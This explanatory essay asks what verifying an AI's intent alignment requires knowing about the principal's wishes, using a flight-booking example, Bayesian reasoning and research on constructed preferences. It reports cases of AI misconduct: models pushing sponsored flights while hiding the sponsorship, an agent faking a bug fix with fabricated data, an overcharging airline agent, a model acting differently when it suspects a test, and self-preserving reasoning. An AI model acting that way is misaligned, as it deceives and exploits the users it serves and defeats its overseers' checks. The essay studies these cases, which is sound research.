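# What checking intent alignment requires knowing about the principal's intentions

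## What intent alignment compares with what

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person or body it acts for wants. Intent alignment is one of several things researchers mean by "AI alignment", the general name for the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions or values. Anyone checking whether a system is intent-aligned must learn what it is aiming at. They may also have to learn something about the human, because the definition refers to what the human wants, and people seldom spell that out in full.

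*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the term must say what should align with what. The paper finds three main answers in the literature. Some researchers compare an AI's measurable behaviour with what its developers intended. Others compare AI systems, in the social settings where people use them, with an outside moral standard. Researchers who worry about AI systems seizing control ask what a very capable system would be optimising for, and whether that target is safe. Intent alignment is a claim about an AI's goals. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a common definition of alignment covers goals and values as well as behaviour, but most current research deals with behaviour alone, because scientists still know little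 about what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

### Christiano's definition

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano first proposed this as the meaning of "alignment". By 2021, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

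Christiano's model for intent alignment is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes but would be no better aligned. However, Christiano doubts that it means much to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if the assistant cannot even recognise H or communicate with H.

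Christiano illustrates the definition with an example in which A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants". On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the phrase refers to the thing H actually wants, which is oranges, and A is not trying to get them. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the phrase is part of A's own aim. A is trying to do whatever H wants, and buys apples because of a false belief about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned.

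The ambiguity is much older than AI research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces it with a sentence from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that he believes a particular person is one. Verbs of wanting are ambiguous in a similar way. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, discusses another of Quine's examples, "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). The speaker may want relief from "slooplessness", so that any sloop would do, or may have one particular sloop in mind. Crawford warns that this contrast does not map neatly onto *de dicto* and *de re*, though many commentators have treated the two distinctions as the same. These technical disputes matter less for intent alignment than whether "what H wants" is part of the content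 of A's aim or only an onlooker's way of picking out the oranges.

The *de dicto* reading also excludes some cases. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI which merely wants the same things as H does not satisfy Christiano's definition. For example, an AI with a fixed drive to collect apples might happen to work for an apple-lover. It brings H the right fruit, so it passes on the *de re* reading. But it would keep bringing apples if H came to prefer oranges, because its aim never depended on H's wishes. On Carlsmith's account, an intent-aligned AI acts on something like a hypothesis about what H wants. Christiano applies this to the AI's questions as well. Whether an aligned AI asks "apples or oranges?" should depend on its best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is already, and how annoying H would find the interruption.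 It can get this wrong too and still be aligned.

Christiano concedes that a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, is also defensible. He likes them less because they include many other problems that he considers less urgent and expects to need quite different techniques.

### Aims, competence and results

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) places the definition of intent alignment within the larger problem of creating an agent that behaves as a human wants. One way to divide this problem is to first create an agent that intends to do what the human wants, and then make it competent enough to succeed. This division is attractive because an agent with the right intent will go wrong by mistake, not out of malice, which may rule out the most damaging kinds of behaviour.

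Carlsmith gives a case in which an AI fails only in competence. Its designer intends it to make money on the stock market, but it loses money because it wrongly predicts which way a share price will move. The loss was unintended, but Carlsmith does not call the AI's behaviour misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. The distinction is not always this clear, and Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of it. He credits Christiano with a complication in the stock-market case. Given the AI's false belief about the share price, its designer would have preferred it to be trying to *lose* money. In that sense, the AI was trying to do something the designer did not want, and one can call it aligned only by considering its objectives and abilities together in a common-sense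 way.

Results are further removed from intent than competence is. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He also warns that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so people can describe almost any bad result afterwards as "unintended". His remedy is to fix the intention, or whatever other target one chooses, in advance and independently of the outcome, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. This is part of his argument for a much larger claim, that alignment in general has no well-defined target. One can doubt that claim and still accept the remedy. It is easier to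 apply to one person's errand than to a society's values, though even for an errand somebody has to choose among the four meanings.

Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) uses "intent alignment" for a different property from Christiano's. It calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that humans would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic, and "intent aligned" if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned. The behavioural objective is roughly the goal that an ideal observer with unlimited data would infer from the agent's behaviour. Considering the optimal policy leaves out the agent's mistakes, so Hubinger, like Christiano, sets incompetence aside. But Christiano compares the AI's aim with the wishes of an operator, which the AI must be trying to serve, while Hubinger compares it with human judgement of the actions it would lead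 to. An AI with a harmless fixed aim of its own could therefore meet Hubinger's definition without trying to do anything for anybody.

### The parts of a check

Checking intent alignment in Christiano's sense requires an estimate of what the AI is aiming at, a version of the human's wishes to compare it with, and a test of whether the two match.

The **principal** is the person or body the AI acts for. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may know more than the principal does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies this framework to AI and traces misalignment either to a badly specified objective or to information that one side has and the other lacks. Christiano writes about an operator and Carlsmith about designers. These may be different people with different wishes, so a check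 requires specifying the principal. The **verifier** is whoever carries out the check. A customer who looks over what an AI has bought for her is both principal and verifier, while an outside auditor is only a verifier. The **comparator** is the version of the principal's wishes that the verifier compares with the AI's aim.

An AI's aim is hard to estimate. Kenton and colleagues note that asking the AI what it is trying to do would not be sufficient, since nobody would know whether to trust the answer, and they find it unclear whether the systems of their day had intentions at all. The verifier also cannot assume that the AI's aim matches its training objective. Christiano's counterexample is human evolution, which optimised people for reproductive fitness without giving them the aim of maximising it.

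Yet he thinks the other half of his definition, "what H wants", "is even more problematic than 'trying.'" He counts it as part of the alignment problem to clarify this expression and put it in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour, and he says that without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. This is consistent with his remark that alignment is not "the problem of figuring out which thing is right" if we separate what "H wants oranges" means from whether it is true. Saying what it is for H to want something is part of the alignment problem, while finding out that H wants oranges is a matter of the AI's knowledge.

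The everyday verb "want" covers at least three states of mind:

- A *desire* is an attraction to some outcome, one of the many that a person has to balance against each other before deciding anything, as Malle and Knobe (2001), in *Desire and Intention*, describe it.
- A *preference* is a comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", whereas one can desire a thing without comparing it with anything.
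- An *intention* is what the person has settled on doing, and it involves a commitment that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), makes it more than the strongest desire.

"Wish" can serve for all of these where the difference does not matter. A choice among them still leaves the comparator open, because a verifier might take the principal's wishes as they stand, or as they would be with better information, or might ask what the principal would approve of if shown the AI's act. (Kenton and colleagues cite a longer list of possible targets, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that runs from instructions to the values of a society.)

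How the verifier checks whether aim and comparator match depends on how the definition is read. On the *de re* reading, the verifier compares "buy apples" with "oranges" and sees that they differ. On the *de dicto* reading, the verifier looks for an AI whose aim is to do what H wants, and then has to check whether "what H wants" means the same thing in the AI's aim as in the comparator. One AI might be trying to carry out H's instruction to the letter, and another to do what H would ask for if H knew all the facts. Both would fit the description "trying to do what H wants", but they could act quite differently.

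### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose a traveller, the principal, tells an AI agent, "book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". The agent finds three options: a €60 flight with a 22-hour layover, a direct flight at 6 a.m. for €95, and a direct flight at noon for €140.

If "cheapest" is taken literally, she has asked for the €60 ticket. But a 22-hour wait and two flights take about a full day, so if she leaves on Friday she will almost certainly land on Saturday. It is unclear from her sentence whether "on Friday" refers to leaving or arriving. If she has to be in Lisbon on Friday, the cheapest flight is the €95 one. She may also have meant the cheapest flight that a reasonable person would put up with. That is also the €95 flight, unless a 6 a.m. departure would mean taking a taxi and losing a night's sleep, and she would gladly pay another €45 to avoid that. In that case she wants the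 noon flight. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) attributes such gaps to people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious to them. The request can then have several reasonable interpretations, even for an assistant that is able to book any of the three tickets.

Suppose the agent books the €60 ticket and the traveller is annoyed. If it thought she was short of money and willing to spend a night in an airport, it made the same mistake as the apple-buyer and is still aligned. If it was steering her towards an airline that pays its maker a commission, it is not aligned, although the booking is the same. An agent that chases commissions might also have delighted her by booking the noon flight, and it would still not be aligned.

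Her annoyance is also an unreliable guide to the comparator, because she now knows what the layover was like. Großmann's warning about intentions reconstructed after the fact applies to her too. A verifier who followed his advice would want to know what she wished on Thursday, before the agent began its search. If asked then whether she would accept a 22-hour layover to save €35, she might have had an answer ready, or she might never have considered it and had to decide on the spot.

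## Whether an AI's motives can be checked without knowing what the principal wants

If alignment depends on the agent's motive, a verifier may be able to check it by examining the agent, without knowing what the traveller wants. The verifier could then certify one booking agent for a million customers without learning whether any of them minds leaving at 6 a.m.

Spelled out from Christiano's definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the argument runs as follows:

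1. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants.
2. On the *de dicto* reading, an AI can be trying to do this while holding a false belief about what she wants.
3. So whether the AI is aligned does not depend on what she in fact wants. The apple-buyer is aligned whether H prefers apples or oranges.
4. If a property of the AI does not depend on the principal's wishes, a verifier can check for it without knowing them.
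5. So the verifier needs to examine only the AI.

Step 4 is the weak step because it doesn't distinguish what makes a claim true from what counts as evidence for it. Whether a witness is lying depends on what she believes, not on what happened, so a liar can say something true by accident. But a detective who suspects her of lying will usually start by finding out what happened and what she could have seen.

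Step 3 also needs a qualification. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy described an AI that infers a person's goals from their behaviour but gets them entirely wrong because it makes bad assumptions about how people behave. She asked where "being wrong about what the user wants" stops and pursuing something unrelated begins. Rohin Shah, who was defending the definition, answered that this AI was probably not intent-aligned, though he conceded that the boundary was fuzzy. If he is right, an AI can be so wrong about what its principal wants that it no longer counts as trying to do it, and a verifier cannot tell how wrong the AI is without knowing something about the principal.

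### What a booking shows about motive

A verifier who cannot see inside the agent has to infer its motive from its conduct. Suppose the agent books the noon flight for €140. Either it aims to serve the traveller or it aims to raise her spending, and before the booking the verifier gives these explanations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that wanted her to spend more would probably choose the dearest of the three tickets, say with probability 0.8. The verifier still needs one more number, *q*, the probability that an agent serving her on the available evidence would book this flight. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

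Probability that it aims to raise spending = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *q*)

If *q* is 0.05, the answer is 0.08/0.125, or 0.64, and the verifier has good reason to be suspicious. If *q* is 0.6, the answer is 0.08/0.62, or 0.13, which is barely above the 0.1 the verifier started with. If *q* is 0.8, the booking is no evidence either way, and if *q* is higher than that, the booking counts slightly in the agent's favour.

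The agent's conduct is the same in all these calculations, but the assumptions about the traveller and what the agent could know about her change. If the agent had only her one sentence, which included the word "cheapest", 0.05 may be about right. If it also knew that she had turned down early departures on her last six trips, or that a taxi to the airport at 4 a.m. would cost her €50, 0.6 is more reasonable.

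The formula does not include her actual wish. She may have wanted the €95 flight after all, but if her past bookings suggested she would prefer noon, *q* is high and the agent probably made an honest mistake. If she is delighted with the noon flight but the agent had no reason to expect that, *q* is low and her delight does not clear the agent. So the *de dicto* argument is partly right, since the verifier does not need to know exactly what she wanted. But the verifier must judge what the agent's evidence suggested about her wishes, which requires a model of her, or at least of travellers like her.

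Watching the agent for longer does not solve this problem, because a mistake about what the principal wants distorts the conclusion more as the record grows. Suppose the agent books the most expensive flight on ten similar trips, and the ten choices are independent. If *q* is 0.6, the probability that it aims to raise her spending rises from 0.1 to 0.66. If *q* is 0.85, as it might be for someone who hates early mornings, the same ten bookings lower that probability from 0.1 to 0.06.

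*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this example. Language models acted as flight-booking assistants, with standing instructions from the operator that encouraged them to favour certain airlines. They had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers could interpret this as favouring the company over the user because they had invented the user and defined her benefit from a flight as *V* − *c*/*w*, where *V* is the flight's value to her, *c* its cost and *w* her wealth. *V* cancels out when they compare the two flights, which amounts to assuming that she values both equally. An agent serving such a user has no reason to pick the more expensive flight, so *q* is close to zero by design, whereas for a real traveller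 somebody has to estimate it.

The 0.8 also depends partly on the customer, since an agent that wants revenue has to consider what the customer will buy. When Wu and colleagues gave the user only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. The researchers link this to the models' inference that a flight the user cannot afford is unlikely to sell.

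Rates like these also depend on the details of how they are measured. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. At first they allowed too little output for the second model that judged the answers, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%. After they fixed this, ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. An agent intent on raising spending would surely be harder to divert. Perhaps these models have no settled aim of either kind, a possibility that the two-way calculation above leaves out.

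### Telling a mistake from a different aim

An AI's serious failure to do what its principal wanted is evidence of a bad motive only if some rival aim predicts the failure better than an honest mistake does. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected 698 incidents from users' online reports, includes a coding agent that was supposed to "clear the cache" and instead deleted everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs. We don't need to know much about the user to know that this was unwelcome. But it is hard to think of an aim that would lead an agent to do it, and the paper accepts that poor interpretation of instructions may explain such cases better than a hidden objective.

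An AI's motive can be unclear even when the principal's wish is clear. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a test in which an airline agent told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his explicit consent to that amount, and then charged him $209. The paper calls this a "bait-and-switch", which suggests a motive, but it also reports that the underlying model, Mistral Large 3, invented flight numbers and policy rules. A general habit of making things up would explain all of this, while a plan to overcharge would explain only the price. Learning more about the customer would not help decide between these explanations, because he had already agreed to a specific price.

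Records of real use tend to show that an agent failed to do what the user wanted, but not why. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents. It separates failures to carry out an explicit instruction from failures to infer what the developer meant, and counts either only when the developer visibly corrects the agent or objects. The same correction could follow whether the agent honestly misread the developer or had a different aim. If the developer had expressed no instruction or intention on the matter, the study counts no misalignment, because there is nothing to compare the agent's work with.

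Other researchers look for the motive in the agent's written reasoning. In *ConflictBench* (2026), an AI that fails to save a human still counts as aligned if its reasoning treats the rescue as its sole objective throughout and the plan fails through miscalculation. It counts as misaligned if it reasons that it must preserve itself for future tasks. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that operate computers, checking whether the agent planned a harm or caused it by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. In both cases, the researchers had first settled what the human wanted. ConflictBench can assume that people want to be rescued. The rubric for computer-use agents excludes cases in which the instruction implied the harm so strongly that the agent had no reasonable alternative, and applying that exclusion requires a judgement about what the user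 was asking for.

### If the verifier could read the AI's goal

Suppose research into the inner workings of AI models let a verifier locate whatever in the agent steers its choices. The verifier would still have to work out what it represents, which might be what the traveller wants, what she will approve, or what she literally said. These usually coincide, so an agent could handle hundreds of ordinary bookings without revealing which one it is following.

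An AI could realistically be motivated by approval. Kenton and colleagues describe a common training method in which people evaluate an AI system's behaviour and a model of their evaluations supplies the reward, so the system is rewarded for whatever the evaluators approve of. One agent in *Scheming in the wild* repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a bug when it had not, then made up data to show the fix working. It explained that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry".

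The verifier can tell the candidates apart only in cases where they lead to different actions. Suppose the traveller would in fact gladly pay for the noon flight.

| Situation | Aims at what she wants | Aims at her approval | Aims at her literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest flight is direct and leaves at noon | Books it | Books it | Books it |
| The cheapest flight has a 22-hour layover, and she will see the full itinerary before rating the agent | Noon, €140 | Noon, €140 | Layover, €60 |
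| The same, but she will see only the price before rating the agent | Noon, €140 | Layover, €60 | Layover, €60 |

The second situation exposes the literal-minded agent, and the third exposes the one that seeks her approval. But the verifier must know that she prefers the noon flight to grade the answers. In the last situation, a verifier who believed she was willing to wait 22 hours to save €80 would fail the only aligned agent and pass the other two.

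### Evidence that needs less knowledge of the principal

A defender of the *de dicto* argument can reply that some tests avoid much of this. The verifier could keep everything about the traveller fixed and vary only what would matter to an agent with a suspected rival aim. If the agent books one flight when she will see the itinerary and another when she will not, it is probably seeking her approval, whichever flight she would have liked.

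*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to look for agents that steer travellers towards products that pay a higher commission. Simulated travellers consider the same travel package twice, once with a message from an agent that knows it is selling for commission and once with a bare factual description. In one set-up, the sales message produced 7.7 more acceptances per hundred pairs. Liu also checks separately for faults such as refusals and leaked internal codes, to avoid mistaking them for steering. The difference could come from sales language in general rather than from commission, and Liu still had to give each simulated traveller a budget and a valuation of the package. Even so, such differences are evidence about motive that can be gathered without knowing what a particular traveller wants.

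Each comparison can rule out only the rival aim it was built to detect. An agent with a fixed aim of minimising travel time would ignore both commissions and itinerary displays, so it would pass. To show that an agent's choices follow its principal's wishes, a tester must vary those wishes, or at least the agent's evidence about them, and know what would count as following them.

The verifier can also read the agent's instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly tells its agent to favour certain sellers even when they are more expensive, and argues that this may breach the duty of loyalty that human agents owe by law. A verifier who found such an instruction could assign a higher prior probability to a bad aim without asking the customer anything. The instruction would not prove the aim, because models differ in how often they act on such instructions. Wu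 and colleagues found that, when given the same encouragement to favour sponsors, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 28%.

The evidence is even better if the agent admits that it is departing from the intended task. If its reasoning includes "she wants the 6 a.m. flight, but the noon one pays more", the verifier hardly needs to work out independently what she wants, because the agent has already stated what it thinks she wants. Shah offers a similar criterion in a reply to Kosoy in the comments on *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*: it would be hard to call an AI intent-aligned if it can predict that the user would refuse an irreversible action and goes ahead anyway. But an agent can depart from an instruction and still do what the principal wants. One that writes "she said cheapest, but she can't stand early flights" may be serving her very well,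 and whether that is a fair reading or an excuse depends on what she wants.

Admissions are also more informative than denials, since an agent with something to hide would deny it too. But some admissions are unreliable, because an agent that fakes results to placate its user might fake an explanation for the same reason. Automated judges of reasoning need similar caution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures into types, including pursuing the wrong objective. The model's classifications were almost perfectly consistent across runs, but the evidence that they were correct comes from the researchers' own spot checks.

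The agent's efforts to find out what the principal wants may be the best evidence of its motives. Whatever she wants, an agent that aims to do it has a reason to ask, check and defer to her answer. Suppose an agent serving her would ask about the departure time with probability 0.5, and one that aims to raise her spending would ask with probability 0.1. If the agent asks, the probability that it has the bad aim falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. If she then chooses noon, the €140 booking is no longer suspicious.

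Failing to ask is much weaker evidence, because according to *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) language models often answer immediately when they would do better to find out more. Some questions are also sales pitches. When users in another experiment by Wu and colleagues asked to book with a particular airline, every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. This might have been a helpful check on what the user wanted, but the models that did it concealed the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. A very rough idea of what the principal wants is enough to judge that concealment, since almost anyone would want to know that an adviser has a stake in the advice.

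Finally, a verifier could run all these tests on invented principals, whose wishes are written down, and then trust the agent with real ones. This is a sensible way to begin, but it assumes that the agent behaves the same way with both. *Scheming in the wild* reports cases in which Google's Gemini misidentified a real conversation as a test and adjusted its answers, so a model's behaviour may depend on whether it identifies the person as real. It may also depend on who the person is. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An agent that passed its tests with an invented student on a tight budget might therefore behave differently towards a real surgeon.

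## Intentions that are incomplete or not yet formed

When testers invent a traveller to test a booking agent, they can give her a preference about everything that affects the booking. A real traveller may want to fly to Lisbon on Friday but have no preference about layovers, so a verifier cannot discover one. Before judging how well the agent matched her intention, the verifier has to know which parts of the booking her intention covered.

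### Intentions as partial plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of incomplete intentions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait until it is time to act. Part of his answer is that they may not have enough time to deliberate then. People also need to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with others, which they can do only if they settle some matters in advance.

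*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) treats intentions as elements of larger plans, which are usually partial. For example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. He will have to settle these details in time to catch his flight, but the partial plan already guides his thinking. It gives him a problem to solve, and his plans together rule out some solutions. He could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus afterwards, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

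In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turn this account into a design for artificial agents. They say a plan can be partial in two ways. It can leave some periods of time unplanned, or it can settle an end and leave the means for later, as when someone decides to pick up a book at the bookstore before choosing a route or a credit card. They think such gaps are sensible because people cannot foresee their circumstances well enough for detailed plans about the far future to be worth the effort.

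The traveller's intention is partial in the second way. She has settled on Lisbon, Friday and a low price, and may have left everything else for later or for the agent. But her other plans also limit which flights will do. If she intends to have breakfast with her sister at home on Friday, she cannot take the 6 a.m. flight, even though she has no view on departure times. A verifier who considers only her instruction might conclude that the departure time was up to the agent.

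Bratman also holds that intentions are *stable*. Once a person has decided to do something, she normally does not reconsider, sometimes even after learning something that would have changed her decision. In his example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to go in anyway, even if a fresh decision would have favoured the concert. Stability comes in degrees. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's remark that some plans give way to a slight surprise and others only to something like an earthquake. Makowski objects that Bratman sets aside cases in which people drop an intention without reconsidering it, which Makowski thinks is common in unstable surroundings.

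Even with that exception, the stability of intentions helps the verifier. If the traveller had decided to fly on Friday when she gave the instruction, she probably still intends to when the agent makes the booking an hour later. The verifier cannot presume anything similar about the layover if she never made a decision about it.

### Three kinds of missing detail

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, draw on Bratman in a review of 198 papers about interactive AI systems for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design. Users of these systems rarely specify everything, so the system has to decide some details itself. The review distinguishes three kinds:

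- An **open detail** ("underconstrained" in the review) is a matter the intention leaves free, so that any reasonable choice satisfies it.
- An **unexpressed detail** ("underexpressed") is a matter on which the user has a definite wish that she has not conveyed.
- An **unformed detail** ("indeterminate") is a matter on which she has no wish yet but would form one when faced with options.

Open and unformed details both leave an intention partial in the sense Bratman describes. When a detail is unexpressed, the intention is complete but the person hasn't fully stated it. Ram and colleagues use these categories to classify what a system's design assumes about its users, because they could not determine the users' states of mind from papers about the systems. A verifier has to apply them to an actual person.

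Suppose two airlines offer the same noon flight at the same price, and the traveller does not care which one she takes. The airline is then an open detail, so the verifier has to find out which bookings she would accept and check that the agent chose one of them. There is no further fact about which airline she wanted. However, an agent that always picks the airline paying a commission probably has a second aim.

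The arrival time may be a detail she left unexpressed. If she has to be at a wedding dinner in Lisbon on Friday evening and forgot to say so, the €60 itinerary conflicts with a fact about her because it lands on Saturday. The verifier can discover this by asking her or looking at her calendar. Listeners often infer such details from what a speaker says, so the verifier would also need to consider whether the agent had enough evidence to infer this one.

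She may not have formed any intention about the layover. If she has never considered whether she would wait 22 hours to save €35, she has no wish for the agent's booking to match or contradict. The verifier can still check whether the booking respects what she has settled, and whether an agent trying to serve her would have noticed that she might care about the layover and raised it with her. Her reaction to the ticket expresses a wish that she formed after the agent acted.

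These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because her instruction leaves out the detail in every case. Asking her will usually identify the details she left open, because she will say she doesn't mind. But if she answers "noon, please", she may be reporting a wish she already had or one she formed on hearing the question. Ram and colleagues make the same point about interfaces, where a follow-up question can help one user state a preference and another discover one. A verifier could ask in several ways, since her answer should not depend on how the question is asked if the wish existed beforehand.

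### Preferences constructed on the spot

Theories of rational choice assume that people's preferences don't depend on the method used to elicit them. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic calls this assumption procedure invariance and reviews experiments in which it fails. He concludes that people often construct their preferences during elicitation rather than just revealing ones they already had.

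Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report an experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. The players first chose between two bets with the same expected value (the average result over many plays). One bet offered a high probability of a modest win and the other a low probability of a large win. One of the pairs was:

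- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, worth (11 × 12 − 24)/12 = 9 chips on average
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5, worth (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9 chips on average

Later the players saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then generated a random offer. If the offer met or exceeded the player's price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise the player had to play it. Under these rules, players do best by naming the price at which they are indifferent between selling the bet and playing it.

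The researchers analysed 484 pairs of responses to bets with a positive expected value. Players chose the safer bet 229 times, but in 185 of these cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they later put a higher price on the safer one in only 25 of 255 cases (10%), so carelessness does not explain the reversals well. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little for the bet's other features. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets.

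According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding by controlling for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. He also describes a version without gambling, in which people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time. Similarly, a verifier might ask the traveller which of the three tickets she would take, or how much she would pay to avoid the layover. Her answers might imply different bookings, because the second question draws attention to money.

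Asking one of these questions again may not reveal the problem. In a transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student was asked three times to choose between two bets and chose the safer one each time. He also priced each bet three times, always at 400 points for the safer one and at 500 or more for the riskier one. His choices and his prices were each consistent, but they ranked the bets in opposite orders.

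These experiments do not show that people lack stable preferences in general. In the casino, players' choices and prices agreed in 274 of the 484 cases (57%), even though the researchers had matched the bets closely enough to leave little reason to favour either. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners replaced money. Two research teams eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, but the return to a baseline also suggests that part of a person's preferences lasts beyond the decision.

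Whether the traveller already has a wish about a detail before she is asked may therefore depend on her experience. If she flies to Lisbon every month, she has had repeated experience and feedback, so the verifier can reasonably treat her dislike of 6 a.m. departures as a fact about her. If she has never had a 22-hour layover, she may not yet have a wish about one, like a casino player pricing an unfamiliar bet.

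### Discovering a wish

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, train language models to help users whose wishes are still unformed. They do this with a simulated user whose wishes become more specific during the conversation:

1. At turn *t*, the user has an *intent state*, *I*ₜ, which is the set of requirements she has formed so far. At the start it might contain only "a poem" and "includes an animal".
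2. There is also a set of *potential refinements*, *R*(*I*ₜ). These are requirements she has not formed but would adopt if the conversation brought them up, such as "includes a pet".
3. The assistant replies. Its reply *engages* a refinement if it asks about it directly or offers something that satisfies it, such as a draft poem about a dog.
4. The refinements that the reply engaged are added to her intent state, so *I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {the engaged members of *R*(*I*ₜ)}. If the reply engaged none, her intent state stays the same.
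5. The user responds, but she can only voice requirements that are in her intent state. If she has discovered "pet" but not "cat", she can ask for another type of pet but cannot say which.

The requirements form a tree, so the user can discover "cat" only after "pet". Seeing enough related options that she does not want can also move her towards the one she does. In training, the assistant earns one point for each requirement the user discovers and loses up to one point per turn for writing too much.

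The rule in step 5 distinguishes this set-up from earlier training methods, which assumed that users know what they want and only need to be asked. This user cannot answer if the assistant asks "what type of pet?", so it would do better to show her a few poems.

Kim and colleagues tested the trained models in simulated five-turn conversations. They scored each model on the share of requirements its users discovered, excluding requirements that were discovered with every model or with none. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 45.2%. The untrained model scored 39.0% when prompted to help users discover their intents, and it produced about 50% more text. The gains were uneven. In technical writing, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, scored 49.0%, while the untrained original scored 49.1%.

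Prompting Llama to support discovery lowered its score in all three domains, because the model mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. This result depends on the rule about what simulated users can say, so it does not show how often real people cannot answer such questions.

The researchers also recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. These percentages are consistent with 25 people per model, in which case the difference between the DiscoverLLM model and the untrained one would be a single person. Some participants said the DiscoverLLM model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

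The main limitation, which Kim and colleagues state themselves, is that they model how users discover their intents, not how they construct them. The assistant can only bring up possibilities that the user is already disposed to want. To build each simulated user, a language model takes an existing text, lists the requirements it satisfies and makes them gradually more abstract. The user starts with the abstract versions and works back towards the specific ones, so if she ends up wanting a cat, it is because the original text had a cat in it. Kim and colleagues accept that real people may begin with no direction and construct their intents entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

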